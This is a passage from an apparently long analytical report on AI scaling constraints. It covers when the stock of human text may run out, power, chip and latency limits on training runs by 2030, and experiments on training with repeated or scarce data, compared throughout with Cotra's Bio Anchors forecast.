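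Much of this text is spam, duplicated or otherwise poor, which lowers the usable stock. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which raises it. After both adjustments, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which summarizes the revision, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion. Epoch AI estimates that repetition multiplies the stock by two to five, so only between an eighth and three tenths of the raw text seems to be good enough to count (our calculation).

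### When demand catches up

They combined two projections of demand. One continues the historical growth in training set size. The other calculates the best amount of text for the compute that developers are likely to have, as in the Gopher example.

If compute grows fourfold a year and the text needed grows as the square root of compute, training sets double in size every year. Each doubling of the stock of human text therefore postpones the date it runs out by only a year.

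In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected good text to run out around 2024. Their revised estimate was 2028, with an 80% chance that models will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI attributes the change to two research findings. Carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated books and papers, and this raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. Models can also train on the same text several times with little loss in performance.

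In all, the estimate of the stock rose from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. That is almost five doublings, so with data use doubling every year, it should have delayed the projected exhaustion date by nearly five years. It delayed it by about four. The projected date is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of the stock. Even if the true stock is three times larger or smaller than 300 trillion tokens, the date moves by little more than a year and a half.

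The 2028 date corresponds to a training run of about 5e28 FLOP with the best balance of model size and data. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 2.7e28 FLOP for 300 trillion tokens. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the two figures are about six months apart.

Developers have a commercial reason to train models on more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, a practice known as overtraining, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Llama 3-70B was trained on ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, and Epoch AI calculated that overtraining by up to a hundredfold could be profitable. Because training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data, a hundredfold increase in tokens per parameter requires only ten times as much text for the same compute. That would still bring the date when text runs out forward to 2025. Fivefold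 overtraining would bring it forward to 2027.

Another reason to expect more demand is that many recent models are sparse, using only a fraction of their parameters on each token. A comment under the LessWrong post *On AI Scaling* estimates that a sparse model trained with 5e28 FLOP might do best with 2.5 quadrillion tokens, several times the effective stock. This rough extrapolation deserves little weight until somebody tests it at scale.

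### The forecast against recent training sets

The most pessimistic date, 2025, has passed without any developer announcing a training set close to 300 trillion tokens. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't normally publish the sizes of their training sets, so the evidence comes from developers that do. Llama 3.1 405B used 4e25 FLOP, which implies about 16 trillion tokens. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, including images.

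If training sets doubled every year from 40 trillion tokens in 2025, they would reach about 300 trillion in 2028, which matches the revised forecast. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because some of Qwen3's training tokens came from other models, and counts of training tokens can include repeats. Developers may therefore have used less of the stock of human text than these totals suggest.

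In a later analysis of training through 2030, Epoch AI widened the estimate to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, counting images, video and audio as well as text. It expects the text on the indexed web to grow by 50% by 2030. But Villalobos and colleagues found no steady growth in Google's index over the previous decade, possibly because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear, or because Google drops the least useful pages. Even 50% more text would delay the date when it runs out by only about seven months.

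### Text that developers may not use

All these estimates count public text, whether or not its owners allow training on it. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, and they can forbid copying in their terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. It found that by then robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of C4's tokens and 28% of the tokens from its most important and best maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4's tokens.

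If developers obeyed all those terms and the rest of the web resembled C4, the stock would fall by 45% and run out about ten months sooner (arithmetic). The loss could matter more than its size suggests, because the owners of the best sources are the most likely to block crawlers.

Some owners sell access instead. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Reddit holds roughly 600 billion tokens of text, so Google's price is about a hundredth of a cent per token per year. At that rate, 300 trillion tokens would cost about $30 billion a year. The largest technology companies already spend far more than that on data centres.

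Copyright claims can cost much more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. For a 100,000-word book, that is more than two cents a token, and the whole stock at that price would cost about $7 trillion. But the settlement is a poor guide to licence prices, because it concerned books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use.

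Legal restrictions on access therefore mainly affect how much text costs and which companies can pay for it. They could make text much more expensive without changing the date it runs out by more than a year or so.

### Private messages, images and video

Private text is plentiful. People sent about 100 billion messages a day through Meta's apps in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that messaging apps together hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that closed platforms such as Facebook together hold a similar amount. Adding both to an upper estimate for the indexed web gives 3 quadrillion tokens, three times as much as the web alone, which would postpone the date when text runs out by about a year and a half.

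They doubt that developers will get most of it. Training on private messages would gravely violate the writers' privacy, and the text is probably worse than ordinary web pages. Rival companies also hold it in separate collections, so no single developer could use it all. Meta has used some of its own share, training Llama 4 partly on public posts from Facebook and Instagram.

Comparing the amount of image data with the amount of text requires converting images into tokens. An image holds at least as much information as three tokens, according to one earlier estimate, while image-processing models often use hundreds of tokens per image. Villalobos and colleagues chose a middle figure of 30. People take a couple of trillion pictures a year, so ten years of pictures come to a few hundred trillion tokens, about as much as the text in Common Crawl.

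Villalobos and colleagues counted each second of video as one image. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. The paper estimated that ten years of these uploads would provide 100 trillion tokens, and that all video would provide around one quadrillion, since YouTube has about 7% of internet traffic. Multiplying the paper's inputs instead gives about 300 trillion tokens for YouTube and 4 quadrillion for all video, which would add as much as two years to the time gained from using video.

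But 30 tokens a second is a high estimate. If a video's useful content is mostly speech, the figure should be four or five. It is also unclear how much a model learns about reasoning or science from video, so these totals are best read as upper estimates.

One advantage of video over text is that people could produce far more of it. Manufacturers made 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would produce about a thousand times as much video as already exists. Most of it would show very little happening, but new recordings might be more useful than the last unused web pages for teaching a model how objects move or how people do manual work.

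### After the public text is used up

An estimate of the stock of human text can show when developers will have to change their method, but not that progress will stop then, and Villalobos and colleagues don't claim that it will.

Developers can keep making models bigger without adding text, which still reduces the model-size term of the Chinchilla formula. Epoch AI calculates that with 300 trillion tokens, the gain would eventually level off at about what 100 times more training compute would have given if model size and data had grown together. The bigger models would also be more expensive to run.

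Better algorithms could reduce the need for text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold (0.4 orders of magnitude) a year. Some of that improvement comes from learning more from each token, though nobody knows how much. If most of it did, the need for text would hardly grow.

Epoch AI expects developers to get past the limit with such improvements, other kinds of data or model-written text. It reasons that AI companies have so far spent far less on data than on compute, and would reverse this if data became the scarcer of the two. Like Karnofsky's reply about bottlenecks, this argument from incentives holds only if the substitutes work.

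A balanced run of 5e28 FLOP already exceeds the lifetime anchor in Cotra's forecast, which is 1e28. Training a larger model on the same text could achieve the equivalent of about 5e30, which is still below the short-horizon anchor, whether that is set at 1e31 or 1e32. The hundredfold gain from algorithms that Cotra allowed would put that anchor within reach. The medium-horizon anchor, which carries the most weight in her forecast, would need about 3e31 even with her full thousandfold gain. Human text alone is not enough for that, so the later-century probability depends heavily on models learning from something else.

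## Engineering projections of the largest training run possible by 2030

Other constraints may limit training runs before the supply of human text does. In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be technically possible in 2030, given the likely supply of electricity, chips and data. It also considered latency, the unavoidable delay while chips compute and exchange results.

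Epoch AI estimated how much of each resource a single developer could get by 2030, converted that amount into FLOP, and took the smallest result, because a training run needs all the resources at once. It entered each input as a range and simulated many combinations. The table gives its 80% confidence intervals, with chips counted in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing speed).

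| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 |
| Electricity, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30–1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, and that electricity will limit training runs first, followed by chips. A run of that size would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. It would also match the existing trend, since the largest runs of 2024 used about 5e25 FLOP and six years of fourfold annual growth would multiply that by about 4,000.

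Bio Anchors assumes much less compute than these projections allow. If the largest run uses 1e26 FLOP in 2025, as in the earlier example, and physical compute then grows about 1.9-fold a year, the largest run of 2030 would use roughly 2e27 FLOP, which is below every range in the table. If Epoch AI is right, none of these limits will hold back the growth that Cotra assumed for this decade.

### Electricity

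Epoch AI estimated the electricity for a 2e29 run by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on H100s that need 27 megawatts (MW) in all. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but three changes reduce the power it needs:

- Chips become about 4 times as energy-efficient by 2030, at the past rate of 1.28-fold a year.
- Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic makes them about 2 times as efficient again.
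- The run lasts 3 times as long, which spreads the same energy over more days.
- 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, and 5,000 ÷ 24 = about 200
- 200 × 27 MW = 5.4 GW, which Epoch AI rounds up to 6

The longer training run is the least certain of these. The 2030 run would take about seven months, compared with 72 days for Llama. Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, cites signs that the training of leading models has settled at around two months. If the 2030 run also took 72 days, it would need about 17 GW (arithmetic).

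It would be hard to supply even 6 GW at one place. The largest American power plant, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW, and big aluminium smelters use around 1 GW. Northern Virginia has the country's largest concentration of data centres, and its nearly 300 sites together had about 5 GW of peak capacity in 2024. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, said that some places could support a 1 GW data centre but that finding one for 5 GW would be difficult. Epoch AI based its range of 1 to 5 GW for one campus on evidence of this kind.

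A developer that trains across several sites could use more power. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would bring this to about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses, such as websites and cloud services, would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI assumed that the largest company would have a third of that and could put 80% of its share into one training run. This comes to about 8 GW, only slightly more than the run needs.

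The 30 GW estimate is sensitive to the growth rate because AI gets whatever power other uses leave. A simple calculation gives AI about 11 GW with growth of 10% a year and about 60 GW with 20%. One of Epoch AI's sources for the 15% rate was a 2024 projection by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry. EPRI has since raised its projections by about 60%. It now expects data centres to use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030 (Blanford, *Powering Intelligence*). That makes Epoch AI's central figure look low, although suppliers may not meet the forecast demand.

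Developers could also pay for new power plants. A gas plant costs between $900 and $2,500 per kilowatt of capacity, while H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt they use. Epoch AI calculates that by 2030 new plants and their fuel would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a developer that could afford the chips could probably afford the power too.

Time is the bigger problem, because transmission lines take about ten years to complete and new plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Epoch AI therefore assumed that power supply would grow no more than utilities and independent analysts forecast, but it thinks a developer who planned three to five years ahead could get much more power. On this evidence, electricity is more likely to delay the growth of training runs than to limit their eventual size.

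### Chips and data

The 2e29 FLOP training run would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia was expected to ship up to 2 million H100s in 2024, and many companies were competing for them.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had enough basic manufacturing capacity, since two million H100s would take about 5% of what it could produce with the relevant process. The shortages were in advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit, and in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Makers of both planned to expand rapidly, so Epoch AI projected that output of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year.

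"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" gives a median estimate that one developer could train on 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030, enough for a training run of 9e29 FLOP. If TSMC used all its most advanced production for AI chips, the limit would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

Chips are therefore less scarce than electricity in this projection, but Epoch AI thinks electricity may be easier to expand. Many companies can build power plants, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. Chip production depends on a few firms with expensive factories and highly specialised workers. Chips could become the tighter limit after 2030.

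Data has the widest range of the constraints. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows as the square of the number of tokens, so a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of about 3,000-fold in FLOP. Most of this uncertainty is about how useful images and video are for training. The low end, 6e28 FLOP, is less than a third of the run that Epoch AI calls feasible, so data could still stop the trend before 2030 if images and video add little. Epoch AI left model-written data out of this estimate.

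### Training across several sites

The 45 GW at the top of the electricity range is available only if widely separated data centres can train a single model together. Each site processes part of a batch, the group of training examples used for each adjustment to the model's parameters. The sites then combine their proposed adjustments before starting the next batch.

The distance between data centres does little to limit the size of a training run. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km fibre-optic loop connecting the main American data centre regions. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round it, and combining the sites' adjustments to the model takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. In 300 days the sites could do this about 240 million times. With batches of 60 million tokens, a guess at the largest that OpenAI used for GPT-4, that is enough for a run of 6e31 FLOP.

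Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second, is a tighter limit. The sites have to exchange an adjustment for every parameter, so larger models require more data transfer. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, the two trips in each exchange carry about 256 trillion bits. One high-end network switch of 2024 handles 51.2 trillion bits per second, so each exchange takes 5 seconds. At that speed, the largest possible run is 3e28 FLOP, well short of the trend.

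Developers can solve this by installing more switches and fibre. Epoch AI expects connections of 4 to 20 quadrillion bits per second by 2030, which would allow runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. A 6,000 km Atlantic cable that carries 200 trillion bits per second cost $165 million. Twenty such cables would carry 4 quadrillion bits per second for about $3.3 billion, far less than the chips would cost. Prices on land may differ.

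Training across data centres has worked over short distances. Google trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre, but did not say how far apart they were. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) puts the demonstrated distance between synchronised sites at 15 to 50 miles. A nationwide network is an extrapolation from this, although the calculation shows no obvious reason it would fail.

### The latency limit

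The last limit in the table would remain even with more chips and electricity. Each layer of a neural network needs the output of the layer before it. Chips can process all the tokens in a batch at once, but the model must finish one batch before it starts the next. The minimum length of a training run is therefore the number of batches multiplied by the shortest possible time to process one.

Epoch AI first considered only delays between chips in the same server. Each layer performs four multiplications in sequence, once on the way forward through the network and once on the way back. Each multiplication takes at least 13.7 millionths of a second, including the time the chips need to share the result, so a layer takes about 110 millionths. Epoch AI rounded this up to 120. For a model with 700 trillion parameters, its assumptions give:

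- About 900 layers × 120 millionths of a second = about 0.11 seconds per batch
- 700 trillion parameters × 20 = 1.4e16 tokens
- 1.4e16 tokens ÷ 60 million per batch = about 230 million batches
- 230 million × 0.11 seconds = about 290 days
- 6 × 7e14 × 1.4e16 = about 6e31 FLOP

A larger model would take longer to train than the nine months that Epoch AI allows, however many chips the developer had. In practice, the chips would also have to communicate between servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to 7e30 FLOP.

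Using bigger batches would reduce the number of batches, but beyond a certain size, extra tokens hardly improve each adjustment to the model. That size probably grows with the model. If it grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, an assumption Epoch AI calls speculative, the limit rises about tenfold. Engineers could also connect the chips more directly, put more of them in each server, or build models with fewer layers.

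Cotra told Filan that parallel processing would keep training times manageable for the low and middle anchors. By Epoch AI's figures, this holds for the middle anchors only if algorithms or networks improve a great deal. With 2020 algorithms, the short-horizon anchor is close to the limit, and the medium-horizon anchor, at 3e34 FLOP, is far beyond it. Cotra's full gain from algorithms would shrink the medium-horizon run to 3e31 FLOP, which is within the range.

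### Projections from 2025

Three later projections extrapolate from past growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 machines that began operating between 2019 and 2025. In that data, the leading machines' computing speed grew 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs doubled and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. The largest machine in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, a power demand of 300 MW and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. At the same growth rates, the leading machine of June 2030 would have 2 million chips.

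EPRI worked with Epoch AI on a formula for the electricity that the largest training run needs:

**growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)**

If compute grows fourfold a year while runs get 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient, the power needed for a training run grows about 2.3-fold a year (4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4)). EPRI expects run lengths to grow only 10% to 20% a year from now on, so power would have to grow faster. Epoch AI's summary of the work gives a range of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year.

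*AI in 2030*, from September 2025, extends the trends in compute, investment and power separately. The table compares the results with the 2024 study.

| Projection | Size in 2030 | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 2e29 FLOP | 6 GW | about $200 billion |
| Pilz and colleagues, April 2025 | 2e22 FLOP per second | 9 GW | $200 billion |
| EPRI with Epoch AI, August 2025 | – | 4–16 GW | hundreds of billions |
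| Epoch AI, September 2025 | 1e29 FLOP | about 10 GW | about $200 billion |

The projected sizes agree. At 40% of full speed, the machine that Pilz and colleagues describe would perform about 1.3e29 FLOP in six months (calculated for this report). But the projections are not independent, because Epoch AI's researchers took part in all four and the three from 2025 mostly extend the same historical trends. Those three show how much electricity developers will want if growth continues. Epoch AI acknowledges that it did not model in detail whether anyone can supply that much.

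Pilz and colleagues did briefly check supply. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of world production in 2030, which seems achievable, and technology companies had already announced spending on the necessary scale. They thought a 2 GW machine was likely feasible in 2028, but that a 9 GW machine in 2030, which would need the output of nine nuclear reactors, would face severe problems with permits and equipment. They also concluded that power would be the main constraint. *AI in 2030* also says that runs beyond a few gigawatts may be impossible to organise by 2030.

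The trend is so steep that a developer able to get only 2 GW of power instead of 6 GW would fall less than a year behind it, provided the power supply caught up afterwards.

Pilz and colleagues also note that training compute has grown faster than the machines partly because runs have become longer, by about 1.4-fold a year. If that continued, the largest runs of 2030 would last 16 months. If runs stop getting longer, either the machines must grow faster than before or training compute must grow more slowly.

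### What one developer can get, and will pay for

The 2024 study's projection depends heavily on the share of total supply that one developer can put into one run. Epoch AI used 26%, with a range of 16% to 40%. It estimated that Google owned about a third of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2024, and assumed that the leading company would devote 80% of its chips to training.

Epoch AI's estimate that training would take 80% of compute in 2030 is partly circular. It assumes that training and everyday use would take equal amounts of compute in 2029 and that training would then grow fourfold, which is the growth the study was meant to test. The error is small, however, because twofold growth would still give training two-thirds of the total.

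A larger reason to doubt these projections is that a leading training run uses only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. If that share stayed the same, the chip limit and the limit on power across several sites would both fall about tenfold, and the largest run would get less than 1 GW of the 30 GW available for AI. Epoch AI interprets the low share as room to grow, since a company could devote more of its chips to one run. But that would leave the company less computing power for serving customers and running experiments.

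Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data centre power and growth in chip production, because investors who pay for one will probably pay for the other. This makes the result more optimistic, because the scarcest resource limits the size of the run, and at least one resource would fall short more often if the supplies varied independently. Epoch AI also assumed that developers would train for longer when power or chips were scarce, which would offset part of any shortage. Longer training looks less likely if runs have settled at two months.

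The 2024 study leaves open whether anyone will pay for such a run. The chips for a 2e29 run would cost about $200 billion, and the buildings for a 9 GW machine would add $90 billion by Pilz and colleagues' estimate. Cotra capped spending at 1% of American GDP, which is about as much as the chips would cost, but she applied the cap to a single run. A run would cost far less than the cluster, because the cluster can be used for years afterward.

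Epoch AI argues that investors might pay because the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, and AI able to do even a small part of their work would be worth trillions. *AI in 2030* adds that the revenues of the largest AI developers have been growing about threefold a year, a rate that would bring them to hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. It still names investment as the key uncertainty, because investors will stop paying if bigger models disappoint them. Growth in training runs would then stop for lack of investment, not for lack of chips or power.

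### Beyond 2030

These projections end in 2030, after which the trend becomes harder to sustain. If power needs doubled every year from 6 GW in 2030, then by about 2036 one training run would need as much electricity as all American power stations produced in 2023 (arithmetic). EPRI expects fourfold growth in compute to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s", unless the economy changes drastically.

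Bio Anchors assumes slower growth, so power would take longer to become a constraint. Extending its projection from 2e27 FLOP in 2030 gives about 1e30 FLOP in 2040, when spending reaches its cap. If chips' energy efficiency keeps improving 1.28-fold a year, a one-year run of that size would need 3 or 4 GW, even with chips running at 40% of full speed. After 2040, compute grows only about 1.3-fold a year, barely faster than efficiency, so the power needed hardly rises.

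This changes in the mid-2040s if chips reach the central estimate of the CMOS limit at that point. Power needs would start to grow as fast as compute, and by the early 2060s a single run would need as much power as the entire United States produced in 2023. These are arithmetic projections for 16-bit training. Latency could become a constraint sooner, since runs on this path would pass through Epoch AI's range for the latency limit, 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, between about 2044 and 2056. Both projections assume that engineers find no way around the limits of present hardware before then.

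## Experiments on training with repeated or scarce data

Epoch AI's estimate that developers will run out of text in 2028 already assumes that they will train on the same text several times. Researchers have tested the limits of this repetition by increasing compute while holding the amount of human text fixed.

### What repeated text is worth

Before 2023, developers usually trained large language models for a single epoch, or one pass over the data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from 10 million to 9 billion parameters, to find out what further passes add (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). The longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, counting repeats.

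Repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to about four passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

Muennighoff and colleagues then adapted the Chinchilla formula. They assumed that a model learns a fixed fraction of what is left to learn from a token each time it sees it, so each pass is worth a little less than the one before. In place of the number of tokens processed, they used an effective amount of data:

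**D′ = U + U × c × (1 − e^(−R/c))**

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and c is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose value. Their experiments put c at about 15.4. They treated parameters similarly, because a very large model is partly wasted on a small amount of text.

As an example, suppose a developer has 100 trillion tokens of good text, which is within the range that Epoch AI's estimates imply before counting repetition. The formula gives (arithmetic):

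| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 4 | 400 trillion | 373 trillion |
| 16 | 1,600 trillion | 1,058 trillion |
| 40 | 4,000 trillion | 1,517 trillion |
| Unlimited | – | 1,639 trillion |

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the finding as negligible harm from up to four passes over the same data, meaningful gains up to about 16 passes, and no further gains after 40.

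Under the Chinchilla rule, the 2e29 FLOP run that Epoch AI thinks possible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens. About eleven passes over the 100 trillion tokens would be enough, but would take some 30% more compute. Cotra's short-horizon anchor, at 1e32 FLOP, would need eleven times as many tokens as any number of passes could effectively provide.

### Overfitting

In this formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Real models eventually overfit, meaning they memorise their training text and get worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen, but excluded the runs they identified as overfitted when fitting the formula.

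Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the damage. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. Their formula counts repeated tokens at full value but adds a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U**

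The first three terms are Chinchilla's, and P is a constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, so a larger model benefits less from repeated data. In a more detailed version that fits better, each extra pass also adds a larger penalty than the one before.

For 500 million tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the 2023 formula gives 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data as the best choice, while the newer formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models. The larger model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller.

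How much a model overfits also depends on weight decay, which discourages memorising by shrinking all the parameters slightly at each training step. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut the penalty from overfitting by about 70%.

### Using more compute to save data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens if compute were free. With the usual methods, their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They improved on this in three ways:

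- **Weight decay.** With up to thirty times the usual amount, bigger models kept getting better. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the usual methods would with 2.09 times as much data.
- **Ensembles.** They trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters raised the gain to 3.75 times.
- **Distillation.** An ensemble is expensive to run, so they trained one small model on the original data plus text that an ensemble had written. A single model of 300 million parameters kept 83% of the benefit of eight such models.

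Kim and colleagues also report a gain of 5.17 times, but this is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to train ensembles. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and saved a copy after every two passes through the data. Between copies they raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, so that the copies would differ. They also trained most copies on the previous copy's predictions.

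After 256 passes, the combined copies did as well as a standard recipe would with about 12 times as much data. After 960 passes, the figure was 12.9 times, so nearly quadrupling the passes raised the gain by less than a tenth. Q Labs, where most of the team works, measured this on its own benchmark, where an ordinary ensemble had already reached about 10 times. The result therefore can't be compared directly with the 3.75 times that Kim and colleagues found against a stronger baseline.

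The most recent of these experiments shows how much compute it takes to make up for scarce data. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) also used 100 million tokens. Under an earlier recipe, the loss reached its minimum of 3.35 at about 1e19 FLOP and then rose. Adjusting weight decay and learning rate to each model and adding ensemble members kept the loss falling to just under 3.20 at 1e20 FLOP, the most compute tested. With unlimited text, a model trained by the Chinchilla rule with that much compute would use about 18 billion tokens, 180 times as many (my calculation).

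### Diffusion language models

A standard language model predicts text from left to right. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden words, using the words on both sides. Each pass hides different words, so the same text gives the model a new task.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 standard autoregressive models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the standard models did best after 50 passes and the diffusion models after 500. For diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to 100 passes, and the constant c was about 500 instead of 15. On a single pass, however, diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute to match a standard model.

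Later work suggests that this comparison was unfair to standard models because they had too little protection against overfitting. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the diffusion models' advantage mainly to random removal of tokens, and reports that standard models can match it with similar techniques.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reached much the same conclusion with models of 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the standard model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, roughly a tie because the measurement overstates diffusion's loss. Hiding words during training still helped standard models a little. In tests on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues estimated that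 it helped as much as training on about 1.3 times as much data.

### Why the exchange works, and where it stops

Compute can replace some data because a model leaves much of the information in a text unused after a single pass. Each example changes the parameters only slightly, so the model learns more by training on it again. Ensembles help because models with different starting points learn different patterns from the same text, and averaging their predictions cancels some of their errors.

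But none of these methods can recover facts or patterns that the text doesn't contain. Kim and colleagues estimate that with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute, the loss would fall from 3.75 to 3.17. With unlimited text as well, their fitted curves level off at about 1.9. So most of the possible improvement depends on having more text.

### Whether the results hold at larger scale

The largest gains in training from scratch come from experiments on about 100 million tokens, a millionth of the 100 trillion in the example above. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves imply that the gains would continue beyond that. However, they fitted each curve to only four dataset sizes, the largest eight times the smallest.

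Besides their own 8.7-billion-parameter model, Muennighoff and colleagues cite Galactica in support of modest repetition. This family of models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, kept improving throughout 4.25 passes over its training data. Nobody trained a matching model on new text, though, so it isn't clear how much the repetition hurt performance.

Other results suggest that scarce data does more harm as models grow. Xu and colleagues found that having less unique text hurt larger models more. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from limited collections. Repetition barely harmed the smallest models, but the harm rose rapidly for larger ones. The larger models also trained for longer and so saw each document more often, so the effect of size alone is hard to separate.

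Kazdan and colleagues also found that training on a document and training on its translation change a capable model's parameters in similar ways, but much less so for weaker models. Much of the web may therefore be repetition for a very capable model, and counting tokens may overestimate how much useful text there is.

Even if the small-scale results hold, the more elaborate methods may not matter much before 2030. Baron and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a second ensemble member is worth training once compute exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9. That threshold is about 2e19 FLOP when U is 100 million tokens and about 6e30 FLOP when U is 100 trillion. The larger figure is nearly thirty times the compute of the training run that Epoch AI considers possible by 2030 (own calculation), but it extrapolates the rule far beyond the data it is based on.

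The methods would matter more for the later-century anchors, but the gains measured so far are too small to meet those anchors' data needs. Even with all the algorithmic progress Cotra allowed, the medium-horizon anchor needs 3e31 FLOP. Training on text alone would then take about 10 quadrillion tokens, 100 times the 100 trillion in the example. Among these experiments, Mandal and colleagues report the largest gains for models trained from scratch, about 13 times measured by prediction error and 16 times measured by average test scores. Kim and colleagues report a gain of 17.5 times for further training an existing model on mathematical text, still far short of 100.

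### How little language a child needs

Children show that much greater data efficiency is possible. Suppose a child heard nonstop speech for twelve hours a day, at the three or four words a second that Cotra assumes for reading. By age ten, the child would have heard about 550 million words. Llama 3.1 405B trained on more than 20,000 times as many (arithmetic), and the true ratio must be much higher, because children hear far less speech than this.

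The models in these experiments were trained on about as much language as a child might hear, but they learned far less from it than a child does. The best ensemble that Mandal and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Compute may explain part of the difference. On Cotra's central estimate, a brain performs about 3e14 FLOP in the time it takes to hear one word. That works out to more than 200 times what Baron and colleagues used per word of their text in their largest runs. However, estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, and most of that computation has nothing to do with language.

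Children also see and touch the things people talk about, try out words and get corrected. They start with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts with random parameters. Nobody knows how much each of these differences contributes, so developers can't tell from the comparison what to change. In Cotra's forecast, the lifetime anchor comes closest to covering the possibility that they will learn what to change, and it has a weight of only 5%.

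## Experiments on training with model-written data

Training repeatedly on the same text adds no new data, but developers can also use a model to generate new text and train on that. Producing this synthetic data takes only computation, so if it worked as well as human writing, a shortage of text would never limit the progress that compute-based forecasts predicted.

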